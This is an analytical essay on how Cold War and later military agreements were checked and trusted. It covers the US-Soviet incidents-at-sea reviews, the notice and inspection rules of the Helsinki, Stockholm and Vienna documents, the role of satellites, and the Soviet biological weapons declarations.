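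The annual review was due to open in Moscow on 12 May, but the head of the US Navy, Admiral Thomas Hayward, considered postponing it. Pentagon officials had already thought of postponing it or moving it to Vienna because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. On 29 April a vice admiral asked them to approve a 90-day delay if Hayward wanted one. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued against a delay because it might let the Soviet side claim that the United States had broken the agreement and would have to renegotiate it. Cifrino also pointed out that the review existed to deal with violations, and the Americans now had eight to raise. The delegation went to Moscow on schedule but declined the more lavish entertainment. This annoyed its Soviet hosts, who repeatedly said that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

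Winkler does not report what the Soviet side said about the *Harlan County*. Other cases suggest that complaints could change behaviour. Three weeks after the 1983 review, Navy Secretary John Lehman told reporters that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". The Soviet side had also complained about how American fighters closed in on its bombers, and the US Navy changed its procedures. In a 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler quotes Peter Schoette, a diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s, on hearing a Soviet admiral admit that a pilot had violated the agreement and would be punished.

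The admiral could admit it partly because the reviews were private. American staff stamped the papers they planned to discuss there "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY." Before 1972, *Pravda* and the big American newspapers had often carried accusations about incidents at sea, which are awkward to concede in public even when the photographs are clear. The annual meetings also continued through some very bad years. After a Soviet sentry killed an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson, in East Germany in 1985, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger postponed that year's review from May to November but did not cancel it.

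### Did the agreement reduce incidents?

Pedrozo gives the most specific figures, a fall from 100 incidents a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. The figures come from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral, and Pedrozo does not explain who counted the incidents or what qualified as one. The count depends heavily on the definition. Bogart writes in *Incidents at Sea*, a review of Winkler's 2017 history, that the book lists some 250 adversarial encounters, which is less than three years' worth at 100 a year. The agreement may also have changed the count, since the two navies had no common list of forbidden acts before 1972.

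Other sources also report fewer incidents but give no numbers. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) describes a substantial drop over the first decade, and in 1985 Lehman said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

Some of the early drop in incidents would probably have happened anyway. Moss, following Winkler, traces the incidents of the 1960s to the growth of the Soviet navy, the American war in Vietnam and how close together the two fleets operated. American forces left Vietnam in 1973, within the same two years, and relations between the two governments were unusually good.

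The later evidence favours the agreement more. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean, and Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them. Lehman's remark suggests that incidents had not climbed back towards the old level by 1985, even though good relations were long gone and he was expanding the American fleet, both of which would be expected to cause more incidents. However, he was not a neutral observer of his own navy.

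Zhang is more sceptical in *Beyond Competition*, arguing from American records of the negotiations that both governments wanted to reduce incidents only in ways that suited their other strategic aims, and that the agreement changed the form of the confrontation without easing it. The omission of submarines fits this reading, as does an episode in 1988, when Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. Nobody disputed what had happened. The Americans had entered Soviet territorial waters to assert a right of innocent passage that Moscow said they did not have there, and the two governments had to settle the legal question separately.

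The American experience with China also suggests that rules and witnesses are not enough. The two countries agreed on regular maritime safety talks in 1998 and on rules for encounters in 2014 that borrowed much of the 1972 language, yet the confrontations continued. In March 2009, five Chinese vessels harassed the American surveillance ship *Impeccable*, and two cargo ships among them stopped in its path. The American crew could see who was doing it. But China objects to foreign military surveillance anywhere within 200 nautical miles of its coast, so the two sides disagreed about whether the *Impeccable* should have been there. Pedrozo adds that an agreement between navies would not have covered the cargo ships. The Soviet navy, by contrast, wanted the same freedom to sail the world's oceans as the American navy, so both had a reason to make the rules work.

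### What satellites added

Satellites seem to have played only a minor part in checking conduct at sea. Winkler's account of 1980 mentions them once, tracking Soviet armoured columns into Afghanistan. The Americans sent a ship to watch the naval exercise in the Barents Sea. Raynova's summary of how the parties monitor the agreement lists only the annual meetings and the committee on fixed distances, and includes no counterpart to the SALT clauses that protect national technical means.

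Both countries had satellites for ocean surveillance by the late 1970s. The American ones located ships by picking up their radio and radar signals, and some of the Soviet ones used radar to search for aircraft carriers. These systems showed each navy roughly where the other's ships were, which helped it send something to follow them. But only someone nearby could see whether a gun turret had turned towards another ship, or whether a pilot had passed over a mast at 30 metres or 300.

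### Strain since 2014

Better cameras have since made incidents easier to document, but the incidents have continued. The United States cut most contacts with the Russian navy after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. On 12 April 2016, two Russian Su-24 attack aircraft made repeated low passes over the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic Sea, and the crew filmed and photographed them. The film left little doubt about what the aircraft had done. TASS reported in a headline that the ship was about 70 kilometres from a Russian naval base, which was a complaint about its location rather than a denial of the passes.

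The annual review went ahead in Moscow eight weeks later, on 8 June. *Navy chief* (Copp, 2016) quotes Admiral John Richardson, then head of the US Navy, as wishing for more such talks with his Russian counterpart. The passes continued. In February 2017 an Su-24 flew within 200 yards of the destroyer *Porter* in the Black Sea, 300 feet up and at more than 500 knots. That November a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft, or within five feet by some reports.

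Moss thinks these flights are a reason to reconsider fixed distances. American commanders have a duty to defend their ships against demonstrated hostile intent, but they have little time to judge intent when an attack aircraft is seconds away. A photograph can support a complaint afterwards, but it does not help the captain decide whether to shoot. Russian officials have asked to reopen the question, and the US Navy still opposes fixed distances.

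The agreement remains in force, although its annual review may have lapsed. The latest review that the American side has publicly reported appears to be the one of 25 May 2021, described in the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). Merz's order of March 2022, issued two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, still told crews to prepare for the next review. In February 2026 the two countries agreed to restore the high-level military dialogue they had suspended in 2021, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. and Russia agree to reestablish military-to-military dialogue after Ukraine talks* (2026).

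Other countries have copied the agreement. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members, including the United States, that signed one with Moscow. Denmark is not among them. In October 2026, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that Denmark had turned down a Russian offer to negotiate one.

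## How were notices of military exercises checked?

Rival warships meet on the open sea, but an army usually exercises inside its own country, where the only witnesses are its own soldiers. Satellites can photograph the tanks but cannot count the men in the tents or show who commands them, and the rules on announcing exercises depended heavily on troop numbers and command. Between 1975 and 1990, the European states, the United States and Canada agreed on three sets of measures.

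| | Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986 | Vienna Document, 1990 to 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advance notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Exercises that need notice | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | As in 1986 at first; at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks from 1992 |
| Foreign observers | If the host chooses | Compulsory from 17,000 troops | As in 1986 at first; compulsory from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks from 1992 |
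| Soviet territory covered | Within 250 km of its European borders | Everything west of the Urals | The same; Central Asian republics added in 1992 |
| Inspections | None | Up to three a year in each country | The same, plus visits to check data on forces |
| Status | Voluntary | Politically binding | Politically binding |

The Stockholm Document sets lower thresholds for landings from the sea and parachute drops, which require notice at 3,000 troops and observers at 5,000.

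### The Helsinki record

The Soviet Union accepted the Helsinki measures reluctantly. Soviet negotiators offered five days' notice when the proposal was for 60, according to a State Department cable published by Unredacted (2014), the blog of the National Security Archive. The final text says that states "will" give notice of their major manoeuvres, but also that they do so voluntarily. The exact terms mattered less, according to the cable, than Soviet acceptance of the principle that information about manoeuvres could prevent misunderstandings.

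The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) calculated in its 1982 yearbook that the 250-kilometre rule left about 80 per cent of the European Soviet Union outside the zone. Some Western governments had not been very interested in the question in 1975, and the exemption seemed a fair exchange for leaving out all American and Canadian territory.

The lack of verification was partly a Western choice. According to an internal NATO paper, the NATO allies wanted measures they could check without onerous verification. They had other ways to observe military activity, especially in East Germany, where the wartime allies had kept military liaison missions since the 1940s. Darilek writes that these missions soon became a way to gather intelligence. Major Nicholson, the American officer whom a Soviet sentry killed in 1985, belonged to one of them.

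Even so, Western governments struggled to apply a threshold based on the number of troops. An exercise with 26,000 troops, which required notice, would look much the same from above as one with 24,000, which did not. A few months after Helsinki, NATO (1975) reported that it was hard to estimate the size of Eastern manoeuvres reliably, although the allies had no evidence that anyone was evading the rules.

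NATO countries began notifying exercises sooner than the Warsaw Pact. By January 1976, they had notified seven, including all those above 25,000 troops, according to the British parliamentary record, Hansard (1976). The Eastern countries had notified none by the time of NATO's 1975 report. They had also ignored NATO's invitations to observe, though Romania had agreed to attend a Swiss exercise. The Warsaw Pact had nearly caught up on notices by March 1978, when the British defence secretary counted seven announced manoeuvres above the threshold by NATO countries, six by the Warsaw Pact and one by a non-aligned state, according to Hansard (1978). NATO's first seven notices therefore probably included some for smaller exercises that it did not have to announce.

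Invitations to observers were much less even. In July 1984 a British minister said that NATO countries invited observers to most of their major manoeuvres, while the Warsaw Pact had last invited NATO observers to one in 1979, according to Hansard (1984). Hansard's *Warsaw Pact Manoeuvres Observers* records that Britain's Ministry of Defence had sent three observers to Warsaw Pact manoeuvres under the Final Act, two in 1978 and one in 1979. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, written when the Stockholm talks ended in 1986, called compliance over the decade "spotty to non-existent". The counts of notices do not show whether that was fair, because they leave out exercises that states should have announced but did not.

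The United States also looked for ways around the rules. Its annual Reforger exercise flew troops across the Atlantic to West Germany. Another post by Unredacted (2014) says American advisers called Reforger a "movement" rather than a "manoeuvre", since the Final Act only encouraged notice of movements. Unredacted thought it unlikely that Washington gave notice of the 1983 exercise, which involved 40,000 troops, but had not yet obtained the cables that could confirm this. A satellite could not have shown whether Reforger was a movement or a manoeuvre, because either could involve the same troops and tanks.

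Critics of the Helsinki measures had feared that a state would use an exercise as cover for an invasion, and in December 1980 the Soviet Union prepared to do so. According to the CIA (1983), the Soviet General Staff planned to begin an exercise called Soyuz-80 on 9 December as cover for sending 15 divisions into Poland, where the Solidarity trade union was challenging communist rule. Earlier Soyuz exercises had normally involved headquarters staff but no troop units. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the Soviet chief of staff, told allied officers that their side would probably announce the exercise under the Final Act, though with less than 21 days' notice. President Carter had already warned publicly of a build-up on the Polish border, and the operation did not go ahead.

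### The dispute over Zapad-81

The following year the Soviet Union held a very large exercise near Poland, and this time it gave notice. On 14 August 1981 it told the other signatories about manoeuvres in the Baltic Sea and in the Byelorussian and Baltic military districts. The exercise, Zapad-81, began 21 days later, on 4 September.

Under the Final Act, a notice should include the type and numerical strength of the forces taking part. According to NATO's *Report on the Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE* (1981), the Soviet notice gave neither the number of troops nor the types of unit. Western diplomats asked the foreign and defence ministries in Moscow for these details but did not get them. Western intelligence services probably had their own estimates, but the public figure of about 100,000 troops came from the Soviet news agency TASS after the exercise had started.

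In January 1984 President Reagan reported to Congress that the Soviet Union had violated a political commitment by giving inadequate notice of a military exercise (Reagan Library, 1984). The Soviet Union had announced the exercise on time but left out the troop numbers. Any of the other 34 governments could see this without a satellite by reading the notice.

The Soviet Union also wanted the exercise to be seen. Darilek describes the large Soviet exercises near Poland in that period as an attempt to intimidate reformers there. If so, publishing a figure of 100,000 would have served that purpose. Lachowski and Rotfeld (2002) judge in *Success or Failure* that the Helsinki measures had almost no effect on Soviet military behaviour around Poland in 1981. A notice can prevent a mistaken fear of attack, but it does little when the sender wants to cause fear.

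According to the same NATO report, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Poland and Romania sent no notices between May and mid-October 1981. NATO had no reports of other major exercises in Eastern Europe during those months, so the lack of notices matched what its members had observed.

### What Stockholm added

By 1980 France was demanding measures that were militarily significant, binding and verifiable, and that applied from the Atlantic to the Urals. Brezhnev said in February 1981 that the Soviet Union could accept the larger area if the West extended its own side of the zone. Soviet acceptance of verification took longer. Moscow had treated President Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for mutual aerial inspection as an attempt to legalise spying, and it preferred general declarations for much of the Stockholm conference, which opened in January 1984. It did not indicate until the late summer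 of 1986 that it would accept on-site inspection.

The last argument was over how large an exercise had to be to require notice and observers. The Los Angeles Times reported that NATO accepted higher thresholds than it had wanted. The conference had to end by 19 September, so the delegates stopped the clock that evening and adopted the text three days later.

Under that text, which appears in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, checking begins long before an exercise. By 15 November each year, every state sends the others a calendar of its notifiable exercises for the following year. Each entry gives the area, the expected number of troops and a 14-day period in which the exercise will start. A state may not hold a notifiable exercise with more than 40,000 troops unless it is in the calendar. If the exercise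 has more than 75,000 troops, the state must also have told the others about it a year before that calendar was due.

These deadlines make it much harder to invent an exercise during a crisis. The 15 divisions planned for Soyuz-80 would have included far more than 75,000 troops. Under the Stockholm rules, the Soviet Union would have had to announce an exercise of that size by 15 November 1978, almost two years before the strikes that produced Solidarity. The deadlines also make violations easier to identify, because an analyst who sees a very large exercise that isn't on the calendar can call it a violation without guessing its purpose.

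The notice, due 42 days ahead, became much more detailed. It had to give each country's troops and tanks, the number and type of divisions, the artillery, and the dates and areas of each phase. The tank threshold probably helped too, since tanks are much easier to count in a photograph than people are.

Once an exercise reaches 17,000 troops, the host must invite up to two observers from every other participating state. They are there to confirm that the exercise is "non-threatening in character" and matches the notice. They receive maps and daily briefings, watch the main combat units and, where possible, talk to commanders and soldiers. But they follow the host's programme and instructions. The host can inspect their binoculars and need not show them restricted sites. They attend only exercises that the host has announced, so they cannot help find hidden ones.

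Paragraph 64 has one sentence on national technical means, which states that they "can play a role in monitoring compliance". Unlike the SALT I agreements, the document does not ban interference with satellites or deliberate concealment from them. The next 32 paragraphs deal with inspections.

A state can demand an inspection wherever it doubts that another is complying. The other state must reply within 24 hours and let up to four inspectors into the country within 36 hours of the request. The inspectors have 48 hours once they reach the area. A state can refuse only if, in that calendar year, it has already accepted three inspections or one from the same state.

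### From a satellite photograph to an inspection

Satellites and inspectors could work together. Suppose that on a Sunday in April 1988, an American satellite photographs 350 tanks on a training ground in western Byelorussia. Analysts in Washington check the Soviet exercise calendar and recent notices and find no exercise listed for that area.

The photograph does not prove a violation. Under the document, 300 tanks require notice only if they belong to a division, or to at least two brigades or regiments, taking part in the same exercise under a single command. The analysts may be looking at two separate exercises that share a training ground, or the Soviet army may have called the units out without warning them, in which case no advance notice was due.

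At noon on Monday, Washington requests an inspection, because if it only asked for clarification, it would have to rely on Moscow's word. It gives the coordinates of the area and its reasons for doubt, and says whether the team will travel by land, by air or both. It does not have to hand over the photograph. Moscow can dispute the reasons, but this cannot delay the inspection. Washington can therefore act on secret intelligence without revealing how good its cameras are.

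Moscow must answer by noon on Tuesday and admit the team by midnight. On Wednesday the four inspectors split up, two in a helicopter and two in a cross-country vehicle, with Soviet escorts. They may use their own maps, cameras, binoculars and dictaphones, and can ask the pilot to leave the planned route for a closer look. They may not enter military installations or climb into the tanks. In two days they can count the tanks, see which units are operating together and form a view of whether this is one exercise or two. Afterwards the United States must send its report to all the participating states. The document doesn't provide for a judge or a penalty, so each government decides for itself what the report proves.

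In this case Washington uses satellite photographs to decide where to send its four inspectors. This was probably the satellite's most valuable contribution, since one inspection a year is far too few to search the western Soviet Union. The inspectors then collect details that don't appear in the photographs, and Washington can show their findings to others.

The timetable is a weakness when an exercise is short. If troops are called out for 72 hours and another government requests an inspection 24 hours after they start, its team might not cross the border until hour 60. The inspectors would then have 12 hours to travel to the training ground and inspect the exercise.

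American officers made the first inspection under the document at the end of August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. British inspectors went to East Germany in September, and Soviet inspectors went to Turkey in October. The governments were probably testing their new rights as much as following up suspicions. Lachowski and Rotfeld report no major infringements from then until the end of the Cold War.

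### Governments without satellites

Of the 35 states at Stockholm, only the United States and the Soviet Union had reconnaissance satellites with images sharp enough for counting tanks. France launched a civilian satellite, SPOT, in February 1986, but each pixel in its sharpest images was ten metres across, longer than a tank's hull. A government in Vienna, Helsinki or Belgrade that wanted to check a Soviet notice could send diplomats, intercept radio traffic near its borders or ask the Americans. If the United States accused the Soviet Union of hiding an exercise and the Soviet Union denied it, Austria had no satellite photographs of its own to help it judge who was right.

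This mattered politically because the neutral and non-aligned countries had been the main supporters of the Helsinki measures. Darilek writes that they resented their exclusion from the talks between the two alliances on troop cuts. Under the Stockholm rules, Austria could send two observers to an exercise and demand an inspection, just as the United States could. Even if Austria did neither, it received every inspection request, reply and report. NATO's smaller members also benefited, since they otherwise depended on whatever intelligence the United States chose to share.

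Darilek considers compulsory on-site inspection the key to making the Stockholm measures work, and thinks a refusal would itself have served as a warning. But he suggests that three inspections a year may have been too few to prevent a misunderstanding, let alone a surprise attack. Nothing in the text reserves the three for rivals, so a friendly government could use one. The OSCE, the organisation that grew out of the Helsinki process, reported in a 2010 article on the Vienna Document that states tended to rush to carry out their inspections at the start of the year, which left none for the rest of it.

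The right to inspect also proved weaker in a conflict. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, Russia sent inspectors to neighbouring Macedonia and Albania. According to Lachowski and Rotfeld, Russia complained that its inspectors could not enter areas where American forces were stationed or inspect from the air. NATO and the host governments cited safety, security and a lack of suitable helicopters. The Americans reportedly feared that Russia would pass what its inspectors saw to Belgrade. This was a problem of collateral information, meaning secrets that a check reveals beyond the fact it was meant to establish. Germany and Britain had let their own commanders in Macedonia brief the Russians, and Germany found the American argument unconvincing in Macedonia's case.

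### Exercises below the threshold

The Vienna Document lowered the thresholds in 1992, and a 1994 revision added separate ones for armoured vehicles and heavy artillery. From 1992, the document also capped large exercises, allowing each state only one with more than 40,000 troops or 900 tanks in any two years. But it kept Stockholm's exemption for exercises held without warning to the troops involved. A government must announce such an exercise only when it begins, and must invite observers only if it lasts more than 72 hours. The exemption lets an army test how fast it reacts, which it could not do if the exercise were announced six weeks ahead. Darilek notes that the caps did not apply to these exercises either, so a government could still use them to frighten a neighbour in a crisis. The General Staff could have presented Soyuz-80 as an exercise of this kind.

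*Back to the Future* (Schaller 2018) lists other ways to avoid giving advance notice or hosting observers. A state can split a large exercise into several small ones, hold it on the edge of the zone, or use forces the document does not cover, such as paramilitary units. Splitting works because the thresholds apply to an exercise "under a single operational command". Satellite images can show troops training on five ranges in the same week, but not whether they answer to the same headquarters. Schaller proposes deleting the single-command condition.

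Russia's Zapad-2021 exercise, held with Belarus in September 2021, led to a dispute over whether all its troops should be counted together. Belsat's *Russian-Belarusian military drill Zapad-2021 begins amid fears of non-transparency* (2021) gives the official Russian figures as 200,000 service members and just over 290 tanks, spread over nine ranges in Russia and five in Belarus. The number promised for Belarus was 12,800, only 200 below the level at which observers become compulsory. In questions published by the OSCE, one delegation asked Russia why the whole of Zapad-2021 did not count as a single exercise, and why Russia had not announced it by November 2019, as the rules require for anything above 40,000 troops. The total was not in dispute, since Russia itself had published it.

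Meanwhile, armies had shrunk, which made the thresholds less useful. The OSCE article points out that the dangerous deployments before the war between Russia and Georgia in August 2008 were too small to require observers. Governments also disagreed about whether the rules covered internal conflicts. Russia sent no notice when it concentrated troops for its first war in Chechnya in 1994, arguing that this was a domestic matter and that the news media provided enough transparency. Other governments rejected both arguments.

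### The build-up around Ukraine

In the spring of 2021, Russia moved more than 100,000 troops towards Ukraine and into Crimea. Ukraine used the Vienna Document's procedure for unusual military activities, under which a state can demand an explanation and call a meeting. Russia did not attend the meeting. On 22 April the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, described the deployment as a snap readiness check and ordered the troops back to base, though they left much of their equipment behind.

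The troops began to return that autumn. From November, the American company Maxar published satellite photographs of tanks, artillery and field camps, so anyone could follow the build-up. In January 2022 Russia cited the pandemic and suspended its part in the Vienna Document, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025). Foreign inspectors therefore lost access just as the deployment was becoming most threatening.

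In February Russia and Belarus held a joint exercise, Allied Resolve, which they said was too small to require notice. NATO expected about 30,000 Russian troops to take part. Ukraine and the Baltic states again asked for explanations through the Vienna procedure. Russia would not attend the meetings, and the Baltic states found the Belarusian answers inadequate. On 15 February the Russian defence ministry announced that some units near Ukraine were going home. Western governments compared the claim with their own intelligence and said the force was still growing. Three days later the American ambassador to the OSCE estimated the force at between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel.

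The exercise in Belarus was due to end on 20 February, but that day the Belarusian defence minister announced that the Russian troops would stay. On 24 February some of them crossed the border and advanced on Kyiv.

The satellites had located the troops and helped expose a false announcement of their withdrawal, but they could not show what the troops would do next. Several European governments that had seen the pictures still doubted that Russia would invade. The American warnings also relied on other intelligence. Inspectors might have noticed preparations that did not fit an exercise, but they could not have stopped the attack, and Russia had already barred them.

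### The Vienna Document since the invasion

Russia stopped implementing the Vienna Document for good in March 2022. The German Federal Foreign Office said in December 2025 that the document was still in force and politically binding on all 57 OSCE members. Many other members still exchange data and carry out inspections, though Armenia and Azerbaijan do so only to a limited extent. The current text dates from 2011. Members normally revise it every five years, but Russia has blocked revisions since 2016, and in 2019 it rejected a package of changes proposed by Germany and 33 other states. Russia's position does not seem to have changed in 2026.

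Some observation continues even though Russia does not participate in the document. American officers watched the Belarusian part of the Zapad exercise in September 2025 (The Defense Post, 2025). The Belarusian government had said that 7,000 troops were taking part there. On the final day, Putin said the whole exercise involved 100,000.

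## Did independent checking make the notices credible?

In 2022 Russia stopped announcing its military exercises to the rest of Europe, but it still announces its long-range missile tests to the United States. American satellites can observe both, so the ability to check can't by itself explain why one arrangement broke down and the other survived. If rivals believed Cold War notices mainly because they could check them, governments should have sent less honest notices, and trusted their rivals' notices less, where checking was weak. A few arrangements with little or no verification allow a rough test of this, though they differed from the others in other ways too.

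### Explaining an event and revealing one

A notice can explain an event that the rival will see anyway, or reveal one that the rival would otherwise miss.

Launch notices mostly explain what a launch is for. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a "guardrail" that marks a launch as a test rather than an attack. The receiver needs very little trust, because it can compare the notice with the missile's course, and the sender wants the rival to believe it.

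Relying on a notice that reveals something takes much more trust. Suppose a government declares five laboratories that work on dangerous diseases. A rival may be able to confirm that all five exist, but it mainly wants to know whether there is a sixth, and checking the five can't rule that out.

Whether a notice provided new information depended on who received it. When the Soviet Union announced a large exercise in 1988, the United States would probably have photographed the tanks anyway, but Austria might have learned of the exercise only from the notice. From a notice of an American submarine launch, Moscow learned of something its satellites would probably miss.

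Sensors also create much of the need for launch notices, because a government can mistake a launch for an attack only if it detects the launch. Better sensors therefore made these notices more useful as well as easier to check. So even if governments gave notice more reliably when sensors were good, that doesn't show that they told the truth for fear of getting caught.

### When does hiding pay?

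A simple calculation shows how the risk of detection could keep a sender honest. Suppose a state is deciding whether to hold a notifiable event in secret. Compared with giving notice, it gains G if nobody sees the event and loses L if a rival catches it. If the chance of detection is p, hiding brings an average return of (1 − p)G − pL, which is positive only when p is below G/(G + L). With illustrative values of G = 1 and L = 4, that limit is 20 per cent. Hiding would then lose on average even if the rival caught only one secret event in four, so the rival's sensors wouldn't have to be very good.

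The limit also depends heavily on how much the state has to gain. Secrecy adds little to a routine test of a permitted missile. If G is therefore only 0.1 and L is still 4, hiding the test is worthwhile only when the chance of detection is below about 2 per cent. If a state badly wants a forbidden weapon, so that G is 16, hiding it is worthwhile whenever the chance of detection is below 80 per cent.

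Here p is the sender's own estimate of the chance of being caught by any means, including defectors, journalists and an ally's satellites. L depends on what the rival would actually do after catching the sender, which may be very little.

A second illustration takes the view of the government receiving the notices. As in the example of a month without a missile sighting, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a secret event and the government's sensors never give false alarms. In 1,000 such situations, 100 would contain a secret event and 900 would not. Sensors that catch 90 per cent of events would miss 10, so they would detect nothing in 910 cases, 10 of which contain a secret event. Seeing nothing would therefore lower the government's estimate from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. Sensors that catch only 10 per cent of events would miss 90, so they would detect nothing in 990 cases,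 90 of which contain a secret event. Seeing nothing would then lower the estimate only to about 9 per cent.

Reassuring a receiver takes better sensors than deterring a sender. With the 20 per cent limit, sensors that catch 30 per cent of events are enough to make hiding one not worth the risk. But if a receiver thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the sender is hiding an event, and the sensors detect nothing, that chance falls only to about 7 per cent. A receiver who knew what the sender stood to gain or lose by hiding an event could start with less suspicion, but Cold War governments were seldom sure of this.

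### Other reasons to tell the truth

Governments may have sent honest notices for reasons that had little to do with getting caught, such as the fear of accidental war. Lachowski and Rotfeld list this fear among six conditions that made confidence-building possible in Europe, along with the small number of actors, a fairly stable balance between the blocs and a standing forum for negotiation. A state that skips a launch notice puts itself in danger immediately, even if its rival could never prove a breach afterwards. This would explain why Russia kept the launch notices in 2023 but stopped the six-monthly exchange of figures on nuclear forces that ClickOrlando describes. Fear of accidents is a weaker motive when the activity, such as laboratory work, doesn't look like an attack.

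Reciprocity gave each side another reason to send notices, since a government that stopped sending them could expect to stop receiving them. A government can tell without satellites that a rival has stopped sending notices altogether, but it needs another source of information to discover that the rival failed to announce one launch out of twenty. Reciprocity therefore depends partly on checking.

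Professional channels turned notices into routine work. Duty officers sent them in a fixed format, so leaving one out would have required somebody to give an order and several others to keep quiet. Routine also helped governments tolerate mistakes. Lachowski and Rotfeld found that minor breaches of the European rules usually came from technical trouble, lack of money or inexperience, and that other governments tended to overlook them. If every late notice had led to an accusation of bad faith, the system might not have lasted.

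Perhaps the best alternative explanation is that governments had little reason to lie, whether or not anyone was checking. A launch notice gives away a date and two areas, which the rival would probably learn within a day anyway, and the sender keeps all its missiles. The governments that called for wider launch notices in August 2026 assured other countries that such arrangements "do not constrain any nation's military development or operational needs", in a statement published by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs.

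We can't tell from American and Soviet launch notices whether independent checking made them credible, because there are other possible explanations. Each side could see the other's launches, but misreading a launch was also dangerous, and the notices were reciprocal and easy to give. Arrangements with weaker checking are more useful for judging how much checking mattered.

### Declarations of biological research

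The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the original British draft provided for on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed it when they negotiated the final text. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information every year instead. The exchanges now cover high-security laboratories, defence research, unusual disease outbreaks, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. They mainly reveal what a country has, rather than what it is about to do.

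Satellites are of limited use in checking for biological weapons because the equipment is indoors and much of it has civilian uses. A plant that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons.

The Soviet Union was running a huge biological weapons programme when it agreed to the returns. At the 1986 conference, its ambassador said that it had no biological weapons and was not working towards any. According to Leitenberg's *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (1996), the first Soviet return, dated 13 October 1987, named five laboratories under the Ministry of Defence. Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation with about 25,000 employees, ran many more. Its weapons laboratories came to light in 1989, partly through a later Soviet return and partly through a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes. Leitenberg later estimated that the whole programme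 had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities.

Some direct evidence suggests that weak checking mattered to the Soviet side. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected, recalled that the military opposed any agreement but told the political leadership to sign the Convention. Leitenberg quotes his summary of their reasoning: "without international controls, who would know anyway?" Shevchenko was reporting other people's views from memory, and those views concerned the treaty, not the returns, which came 14 years later. Still, the reasoning he described is close to the calculation above, with a large gain from secrecy and a small chance of detection.

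The United States had, however, monitored the Soviet programme for decades, as the Defense Intelligence Agency's 1986 report *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* described. An anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, downwind of a military laboratory, had caused strong suspicion, and every year since 1984 the United States had accused Moscow of violating the Convention. President Reagan questioned Soviet compliance again in a report to Congress of 2 December 1987 (Reagan Library, 1987), seven weeks after the first Soviet return, so the return did little to reassure Washington. But American intelligence could not determine the size of the programme it suspected. As late as 1992, the count of known and suspected facilities rose from nine to 16 in a classified report, and it soon reached 20.

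Getting caught did not make the Soviet government honest either. In January 1990, after Pasechnik defected, the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict the claim that the country had never had biological weapons, and the ministry backed down, according to internal papers presented in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010). The American and British ambassadors protested that May. In August, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, still had talking points to use with his American counterpart that denied any such weapons existed. Leitenberg counts as many as 15 occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet leadership, without success.

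Boris Yeltsin admitted the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992. American officials complained that Russia's declaration that year was in some respects less informative than the Soviet declaration of 1988. Under Vladimir Putin, senior officials went back to describing the programme as purely defensive, according to Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016).

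Participation has improved but is still poor. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) reports a record 113 returns in one year from 189 parties, and 108 received by 12 September 2025. About two in five parties file nothing even in a good year. Soviet officials once complained to the Americans about the low turnout and a late American return. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, also question whether the returns are complete and accurate, and find that few people analyse them. The support unit has four staff and no power to inspect.

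Accusations of omission continue. According to The Washington Times (2025), the American government's 2025 compliance report accused China of leaving two military laboratories, in Beijing and Lingbao, out of its returns. The accusation comes from a rival, and the returns system has no procedure for settling it.

The biological returns are the best evidence that checking mattered, but they differed from launch notices in other ways too. The Soviet government could not have filed a truthful return without admitting that it had broken a treaty, whereas a truthful launch notice involved no such admission. Fear of accidents also gave Moscow no reason to be open about its biological work. And good checking did not always deter the Soviet government, which built its forbidden radar near Krasnoyarsk, where American satellites were bound to photograph it. The low number of returns is probably a separate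 problem, because many countries that send none have little to declare and few officials to fill in the forms.

### The Hague Code of Conduct

States have much less to lose by being honest under the Hague Code of Conduct, adopted in 2002, because it doesn't ban ballistic missiles. Subscribers promise only to show restraint in developing them. They file an annual declaration on their missile and space programmes and announce launches beforehand. According to the text that SIPRI reproduces, a launch notice should contain the same details that the joint statement of August 2026 asks for. Brockmann and Héau note in *The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* that the Code has no mechanism for verifying any of this.

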